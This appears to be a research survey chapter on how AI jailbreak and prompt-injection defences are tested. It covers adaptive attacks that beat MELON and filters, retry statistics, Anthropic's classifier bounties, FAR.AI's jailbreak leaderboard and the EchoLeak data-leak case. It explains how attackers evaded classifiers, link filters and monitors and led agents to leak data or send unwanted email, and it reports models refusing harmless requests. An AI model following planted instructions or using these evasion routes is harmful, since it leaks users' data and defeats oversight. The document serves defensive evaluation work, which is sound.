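The original papers on most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 per cent. Data Sentinel's designers found that it missed almost nothing, even when they attacked it with an optimiser, but the optimiser was a general-purpose one that nobody had adapted to the defence.

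The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from text planted in the material it read, and MELON blocks it. This defence depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Even without that knowledge, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time by finding, by chance, texts that worked only in the first run. When the team gave it the details of MELON, the attack soon found a way to write texts that worked in the first run but not the second.

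Some of the low attack success rates in static tests were due mostly to the underlying model rather than the defence. The team tested Spotlighting with the standard attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for testing agents. With MetaSecAlign as the underlying model, the attack succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but it succeeded only 5 per cent of the time without Spotlighting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time with no defence and 28 per cent with Spotlighting.

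GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted attacks best. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against it, even with no added defence, so a static test could not have measured what any defence contributed. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases against the undefended model, 49 per cent with PIGuard and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write that prompting defences such as Spotlighting offer no improvement over an undefended model. That claim fits their results for Gemini but not those for GPT-5 Mini, although each figure comes from a single search on a small set of tasks.

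PIGuard was relatively successful, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 per cent with no defence to 39 per cent. A filter can always stop more attacks by blocking more of everything, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of the filter's effect on honest users.

More than 500 people entered the competition, which had 40 prompt-injection challenges, and each challenge was beaten by at least one of them. On 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, the contestants together succeeded in all of them and the search attack in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because dozens or hundreds of people might work on a scenario that the search attack tried only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, one did better than the search attack, succeeding in 75 per cent, and two did worse.

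Later work has found the same gap, though often a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for the static attacks and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the model, the static attacks chosen for comparison, and how hard the adaptive attacker tries.

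It may take very little adaptation to break a defence. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), two other researchers, Schwinn and Geisler, broke both published versions of Circuit Breakers every time with an attack that its designers had already tried. They made three modifications to it. (The attack manipulates the model's internal representation of the input, so it needs white-box access.)

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests safeguards only against an attacker who knows about them. It points out that this is harder than any test the original designers had set, and describes its results as the outcome of a different test rather than a correction, so it would be unfair to conclude that the designers had all been careless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that newer defences, which control an agent from outside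 the model, still get most of their headline results from static benchmarks, whose attacks do not adapt to the defence.

### Static and adaptive scores for the same models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 language models with the providers' content filters left on. Two of its three jailbreak tests are static: "Jailbroken", which is built on the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described, and "Cipher", which uses encoded requests. In the third, PAIR, a second language model rewrites each request in response to the target's replies. The jailbreak scores below are the percentage of attacks that each model resisted. The last column is the average score on four tests of whether a model answers harmless requests, some of which look dangerous.

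| Model | Jailbroken (static) | Cipher (static) | PAIR (adaptive) | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 | 79.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 99.8 | 88.0 | 88 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 | 87.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.3 | 75.4 | 47 | 85.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 | 88.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 | 88.3 |
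| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 | 94.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash and the two Grok models did almost as well as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the static tests. But PAIR, an adaptive attack, succeeded against them between 62 and 80 per cent of the time, and against Haiku only 4 per cent. Much of this difference is lost in aiXamine's overall score for jailbreak resistance, which is 70 for Gemini, because the score is a plain average of the three tests.

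Haiku 4.5 and all five of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters do well on both kinds of test, and the Qwen models scored 97 or more against PAIR. So some models do resist an attacker that adapts, but PAIR is a fairly weak one. It uses the same general method on every model rather than exploiting weaknesses particular to one, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues consider general-purpose attacks on small budgets an inadequate test. A score of 99 against PAIR is good evidence of resistance to attackers of about PAIR's strength.

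Judging by the last column, some models may have scored well partly because they are cautious in general. Across all the models, those that resisted more jailbreaks tended to answer fewer harmless requests (the correlation was −0.39). Qwen3.5-27B answered only 43 per cent of requests in the test whose harmless requests looked most dangerous. But general caution can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini answered slightly more harmless requests than Gemma 4 and still did much better against PAIR.

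In the Cipher column, GPT-5 mini resisted 97 per cent of encoded requests, up from 65 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI has presumably extended its refusal training to more forms of input, which is the remedy that Wei and colleagues' diagnosis implies. The test doesn't show whether that training also works on encodings it leaves out. Within the jailbreak tests, a model's scores on its best and worst categories of attack differed by 47 points on average, so resistance to one style of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

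The commercial models in the table were mostly the smaller and cheaper versions. Deniz and colleagues last tested them in November and December 2025 and ran each prompt once. Nearly all the PAIR scores are whole numbers, which suggests that the test used about 100 requests. With so few requests, a difference of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

### What repeated attempts add

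Running each prompt once leaves out the simplest thing an attacker can do, which is to try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is, as for the invented seller of counterfeit handbags,

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once within 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 500. The developer could still truthfully say that the system blocks 99 per cent of attacks.

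*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests a program that makes small random changes to the text of a harmful request, leaving it readable, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer or it reaches 10,000 attempts. Asked once in plain language, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, answered one of 159 harmful requests. The program got answers to 41 per cent of them within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. It also succeeded on 52 per cent of requests against Circuit Breakers, without using any information about how that defence works.

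With p at 0.6 per cent, the formula predicts 45 per cent after 100 attempts, which is close to the measured figure. After 10,000 attempts it predicts practically 100 per cent, and the measured figure is well below that. (The comparison is rough, because the single attempts used unaltered text.) The formula overshoots mainly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose that half of them have a p of 1.9 per cent and half a p of 0.1 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, but the attacker gets answers to 47 per cent of the requests after 100 attempts instead of 63, and to 70 per cent after 500 instead of 99. The attacker soon gets answers to the easy requests, and most of the later attempts go into the hard ones. Any variation in difficulty has this effect, so putting an average p into the formula always overestimates the share of requests that an attacker will get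 answered after repeated attempts.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described their measurements better:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where ASR is the share of requests answered within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Under this law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by the same factor, so success keeps rising but ever more slowly. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final results, at up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

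*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law, arguing that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty produces curves that only resemble one. It attributes another group's finding, that success speeds up after a very large number of attempts, to the limited number of requests in the data. That makes sense, because once only the hardest request in a finite set remains, the simple formula applies to that request alone. The disagreement matters little for a forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, but would matter a lot for one to ten million.

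Attempts can also lack independence because they are too similar. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a request cannot change the result. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore argues that a success rate for N attempts is meaningful only if either the prompts or the model's answers vary, and recommends counting the distinct responses. In Hughes and colleagues' tests on three models, 500 altered versions of a text request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 copies of the original. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that these attempts were not strictly independent either, because the program sent them in batches of 60 and stopped after a success.

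A prompt that has worked once doesn't reliably work again. When Hughes and colleagues reused successful prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time. Much of the attack's success therefore came from sampling many answers from the model, and less from finding special prompts. An attacker who saves a successful prompt can still expect to need only about five attempts the next time.

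Repeated attempts also increase the effect of grading errors. Most studies use a program to decide whether an answer is harmful. If it misclassifies 1 per cent of refusals as successes, an attack that never works will appear to succeed within 100 attempts 63 per cent of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a possible example. When unchanged requests were sent repeatedly, a check that only looked for phrases typical of a refusal counted 100 per cent of the requests as successes, a language model that judged the content of the answers counted 50 per cent, and an informal human review counted 42 per cent. Hughes and colleagues and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues both checked the apparent successes by hand, so this problem is less likely to affect their results.

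### Whether attackers get that many attempts

A company that runs a chatbot can reasonably object that these experiments leave out much of its security, such as suspending accounts that make repeated suspicious requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say they tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be, and they set no practical limit on computing power. Their search attack also received the filters' confidence scores, which a service would not normally reveal, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning as it responded to their texts.

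The objection is strongest for defences that make each attempt less likely to work. In one of the competition's challenges, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4 per cent succeeded when MELON protected it. If those rates applied to independent attempts, an attacker with five tries would have a 44 per cent chance against the undefended agent and a 2 per cent chance against the defended one. With 500 tries, the chance against MELON would be 87 per cent. A study that records only whether any attack succeeded would count both agents as failures, although the difference between them is very large for a service that cuts attackers off early.

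Not every defence lowered the attackers' success rate. In another challenge, the rate against one model rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent with PromptGuard switched on. The filter can't plausibly have helped the attackers, so the contestants must have differed in skill or effort. That possibility is also a reason to treat the MELON figures with caution.

Attackers also often need few attempts. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. The slowest combination, MELON with GPT-5 Mini, took 110. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to make 100 attempts on each of their requests to GPT-4o, and got answers to half of the requests. Combining methods saves more attempts. Adding a long-context attack cut the number of random variations they needed to reach a 74 per cent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to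 274.

Limiting attempts doesn't stop attackers from practising where the company can't see them. Several of the twelve defences, including Circuit Breakers and PromptGuard, are public, so anyone can practise on a private copy, as the researchers who attacked Gmail's file classifier did. Account bans also target the account holder, who is usually not the attacker in a prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still recommend keeping filters as part of a larger defence, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods can offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness" against strong attackers.

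The retry formula shows how much a limit on attempts helps. To keep an attacker's overall chance of success below 5 per cent, a service that allows 100 attempts needs a model that fails on no more than about one attempt in 2,000. If the service reliably stops people after five attempts, a failure rate of one in 100 is low enough. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts.

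## How the safeguards of leading AI services perform under independent tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues mostly broke general-purpose filters that a developer can attach to any model. The largest AI companies also train their own classifiers against a few severe harms, such as help making chemical or biological weapons, and outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking these classifiers.

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of prohibited requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic worries about these more than about isolated failures. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person with no training would need detailed, correct answers about most of them without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. One forbidden answer would not help that person much,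 but a method that works nearly every time removes the safeguards altogether. Studies differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, so "no universal jailbreak found" can describe quite different results.

### Training classifiers from a written list

Anthropic begins with what it calls a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content it allows and forbids. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and the forbidden content includes help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would not learn where the forbidden subject ends and would refuse many more harmless questions.

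A language model with no refusal training then writes requests of every kind on the list, along with answers. Anthropic uses language models to translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each example comes from a known part of the list, so nobody has to label it by hand. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can extend the list and generate new training data.

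The 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the output classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the service stopped the answer. The service had to check the answer as the model wrote it because users see the text as it appears, and the service can't take it back.

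Training a classifier to do this is awkward. The label applies to a whole exchange, but the classifier has to make a judgement at every token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token counts equally in training, the classifier learns to estimate a 50 per cent chance of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor system, give the error at token t a weight of

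w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σₛ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the classifier's score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the classifier pays no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm ends the answer.

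### What Anthropic's first tests measured

Sharma and colleagues report three results that do not all describe the same system: thousands of hours of failed attacks, a fall in jailbreak success from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, and an increase in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its safeguards in a bounty programme, and about 183 took an active part. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model with no safeguards. None of the 113 reports submitted succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six.

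This prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell such a product, and blocking that much traffic would also have stopped many attacks.

Anthropic built a practical version of its classifiers with a smaller, cheaper model and a list that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, some of them written to get around classifiers, succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing cost by 23.7 per cent. Refusals rose by about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which wasn't statistically significant. When the team applied the same method to a wider list of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent.

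The highest-scoring attacks on the prototype also reveal a problem with the grading. Many attackers reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly innocent, or got very long answers that happened to include enough of the graders' key points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the scoring was the weakest part of the test and that the attackers had found it. Some of the partial successes were therefore less dangerous than their scores suggest.

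A week-long public challenge in February 2025 invited people to attack a working demonstration, again on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got past all eight questions, but only on the sixth and seventh days, so a five-day challenge would have recorded no complete success. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic judged borderline. The other two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

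The participants had two advantages over a criminal. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. But a criminal isn't limited to a week. The 3,700 hours are a poor measure of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, because they include the time of hundreds of people who never came close.

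### The 2026 successor

Further testing found two weaknesses in the first system. An attacker could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material and having the model reassemble it. The attacker could also have the model answer in code names or riddles. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not identify what the code names stood for.

Disguises of this kind make the model less capable, some much more than others. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly under normal conditions, 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in these losses, since an attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

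They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50 per cent more computing, so they added a cheap first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final design the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model that is writing the answer. At each token it computes

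p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers set by training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed ψ in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which combines the scores of the probe and the exchange classifier. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes, which is the condition that defence in depth depends on.

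The table gives the results for each design. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
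| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and fairly certain. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1 per cent as much computing as running the model. The company also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations to 0.05 per cent, but the drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt first system in the table.

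The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than it appears from the table. If it were as easy to break as the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs protected different versions of Claude and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The final design is probably harder to break, since it closes two known weaknesses, but one jailbreak is not enough to measure by how much.

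The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none of them got answers to all eight questions, so Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result for that design therefore underestimated what more capable attackers could do.

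All these tests used outside attackers, but Anthropic chose the questions, paid the rewards and graded the answers. It also tested only its own products.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran the same attacks on models from four companies in the summer of 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest add something to an attack, such as a persona, an encoding, or a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

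The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer attacks. Running every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so the team tried each combination on eight requests per domain, dropped it in any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half, and repeated this with 24 new requests. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

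| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak is looser than Anthropic's. A jailbreak that gets answers to six of Anthropic's eight questions succeeds on 75 per cent of them, so the one high-risk jailbreak found in Anthropic's final design might well have counted as universal on the leaderboard. The two organisations used different questions and graders, so the comparison is only rough.

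The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be due to chance. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and their data give this some support. They also sent each request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model wrote anything. Gemini's service blocked at least 97 per cent of the biological requests and almost none of the others, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every domain except biology. Grok's service blocked more than 80 per cent of the biological requests, and biology was again the only domain with no universal jailbreak. Claude's service blocked every request in all five domains.

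This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that a separate filter in front of the model makes a large difference, even at companies whose other safeguards are weak. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few of the requests about chemicals and explosives before they reached the model, yet nobody got past its safeguards on those topics. The model may have refused, or a later classifier may have stopped the answer.

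Grading errors are another reason for caution about the biology results. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders all rated it harmful, relevant and detailed enough. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If the graders missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked every time would score about 76 per cent, barely above the qualifying threshold. In biology they missed a third, so the same jailbreak would score about 67 per cent and fail to qualify. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations did qualify in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But grading errors may partly explain the zeros in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini, and the totals for both models are probably too low.

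### The cost of finding a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A criminal needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and, if at least half succeed, continues to 103 requests. That number is large enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time, with conventional error rates. In simplified form, the cost is

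C = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × n × r,

where c is the price of a request, s is the share of combinations that pass the quick check, n is the average number of combinations the attacker goes through before one qualifies, and r is a correction for working jailbreaks that closely resemble one another.

Suppose a request costs 3 cents, one combination in ten passes the quick check, and one in 40 qualifies. Each combination takes 17.5 requests on average and costs about 53 cents, so the attacker spends $21 to find a jailbreak. If r is 2, the estimate doubles to $42.

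The correction is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool will find one of the 63 working combinations just as quickly whether or not they are alike. Similarity matters more to an attacker with a different set of techniques, who may lack the one that all 63 combinations depend on.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. Without the quick check, the costs rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same whenever the team changed its assumptions, so it is more reliable than the prices. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes.

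### What zero successes in 1,000 trials can show

Finding nothing in 1,000 trials doesn't mean there is nothing to find. If a share p of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws would miss every one of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) Even this upper limit is a sixth of the 1.8 per cent that FAR.AI measured for Gemini, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more resistant to these attacks. But up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still succeed.

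The 500 expert combinations weren't a random sample, so they don't tighten the limit in the same way. They are still useful evidence, because the expert's choices worked 77 per cent of the time against Grok, compared with 6.3 per cent for random ones, and none worked against Fable 5 or Sol.

Timm and colleagues convert the limit into money and get $14,200. The same figure applies to the biology safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini, where FAR.AI also found nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, says the costs vary more than a hundredfold, but it compares costs that FAR.AI measured with a lower limit that it calculated. That limit depends heavily on how long FAR.AI looked. Ten thousand failures would have given a figure about ten times higher for the same safeguards.

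An attacker could also spend less than $14,200, because that figure is a limit on the average cost of a random search. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations. A better search might need far fewer attempts.

All of FAR.AI's combinations are static, even those with follow-up messages, because the messages don't depend on the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods as too expensive to run on this scale, but acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop working. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about its top two models. It is meant to set a minimum standard, and a model can pass and still be insecure.

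Testers who adapt their attacks have had more success than those who use static ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described two years of testing safeguards with most of the leading developers. His team had broken every frontier model it tested, although dedicated engineering had made the attacks significantly harder. This work predates Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't settle whether they would withstand adaptive attacks, but it does make a clean record against static attacks a poor reason to think they would.

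The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often each service refuses harmless requests. Claude's service correctly blocked all of the plain harmful requests, but the results don't show how many students and nurses it turns away. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct or test models that were using tools.

### Why the tested system can differ from the one in use

In Anthropic's bounty programme, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the code that was supposed to act on its decision let the service send up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a hundred words, before it stopped.

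A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged any part of the answer. They note that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. On a live service, the user would already have read whatever came before the flag.

Tests of repaired safeguards have a similar problem. After the bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the recorded attacks against their improved classifiers, which did better than the ones the participants had faced. But the participants had designed those attacks to beat the old classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the results may not be representative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again,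 but repeating the same jailbreak can't show whether a slightly different one would work.

OpenAI's own jailbreak evaluation tests the model without the production classifiers, to measure how well the model resists by itself. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. FAR.AI sent its attacks through OpenAI's developer API, with the safeguards on. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would underestimate the security of the deployed system. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That figure doesn't indicate how many jailbreaks the search found.

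One model name can cover several products. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI lists the new activation classifiers only for Sol and Terra. FAR.AI tested Sol. When Sol's safeguards against computer attacks block a request, the user can retry it on a less capable model, subject to that model's safeguards. OpenAI plans to reserve the most sensitive abilities for approved defenders, so safeguards will also differ between customers using the same model.

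Timm and colleagues found that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. They tested Grok and Gemini at the highest reasoning level available, which would tend to make both look more secure than they are for customers who choose a faster setting. They tested Fable 5 and Sol at a medium level in the first round, so the clean record of those two models doesn't depend on the most favourable setting.

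Companies keep changing their models. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Timm and colleagues plan to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but the July tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as more resistant than Sol.

A newer model isn't always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall.

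## Prompt injection: attacks through the material an AI agent reads

An agent that sorts a lawyer's email reads emails from strangers, so a stranger can attempt a prompt injection without opening an account with the service. The agent's designers normally intend it to take instructions from the lawyer and treat the emails as information, but the model receives both as one sequence of text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the website passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never executes the contents. A language model has no equivalent way to keep the material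 it reads separate from its instructions. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate may well get an interview by adding hidden text to his CV that instructs the model to approve it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions, because they look legitimate. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary task for an assistant, and a classifier that looks for chemical weapons content would not block it. The researchers also found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

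### From planted text to harm

Shi and colleagues model an attack on an assistant that can read and send email. The attacker sends the victim a message containing the planted text. When the victim later asks for a summary of the inbox, the model calls a tool that fetches recent messages. The planted text enters the model's input, which also holds private information, such as a passport number from earlier in the conversation. If the attack works, the model then calls the tool that sends email to send the passport number to the attacker. The software around the model carries out this call with the victim's permissions.

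The attacker has to write the text without knowing the passport number or how the victim will word the request. Shi and colleagues therefore define the ideal planted text x* as

x* = arg maxₓ E[A(M(u, d, x), d)],

where u is the user's request, d is the private data, and M(u, d, x) is the model's output when it reads both together with the planted text x. A equals 1 if that output contains a tool call that would deliver d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the requests and data that the attacker might meet. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, but an attacker can estimate it from invented conversations, as DeepMind did. Its automated attacks cost less than $10 to produce a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no added defence.

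In a blog note on the EchoLeak disclosure, Willison (2025) calls the combination that makes this kind of theft possible a "lethal trifecta". The agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads untrusted web pages but has no access to private data cannot leak that data.

Untrusted content and the power to act are enough for an agent to do damage. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

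### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that anyone who could email an employee could make Copilot leak the data it had retrieved for that employee, an attack they named EchoLeak. In Aim Security's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the stolen data gets past several safeguards on its way out.

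Only employees could use Copilot. This restriction protects against attackers who need to ask it questions, but these attackers could send an email instead, because Copilot retrieves material from the mailbox and a mailbox accepts messages from anyone. The researchers covered many subjects in one email so that a wide range of ordinary questions would lead Copilot to retrieve it.

Microsoft also used a classifier to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. It could work only if planted instructions looked different from normal correspondence. The researchers worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such classifiers hard to train.

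Copilot could not send email by itself, so the data had to leave through its answer. The planted text led Copilot to include an outside web address containing the stolen information. Whoever runs a website can read the addresses that browsers request from it. Microsoft had anticipated this with a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter caught only links written in one notation, and the researchers used another.

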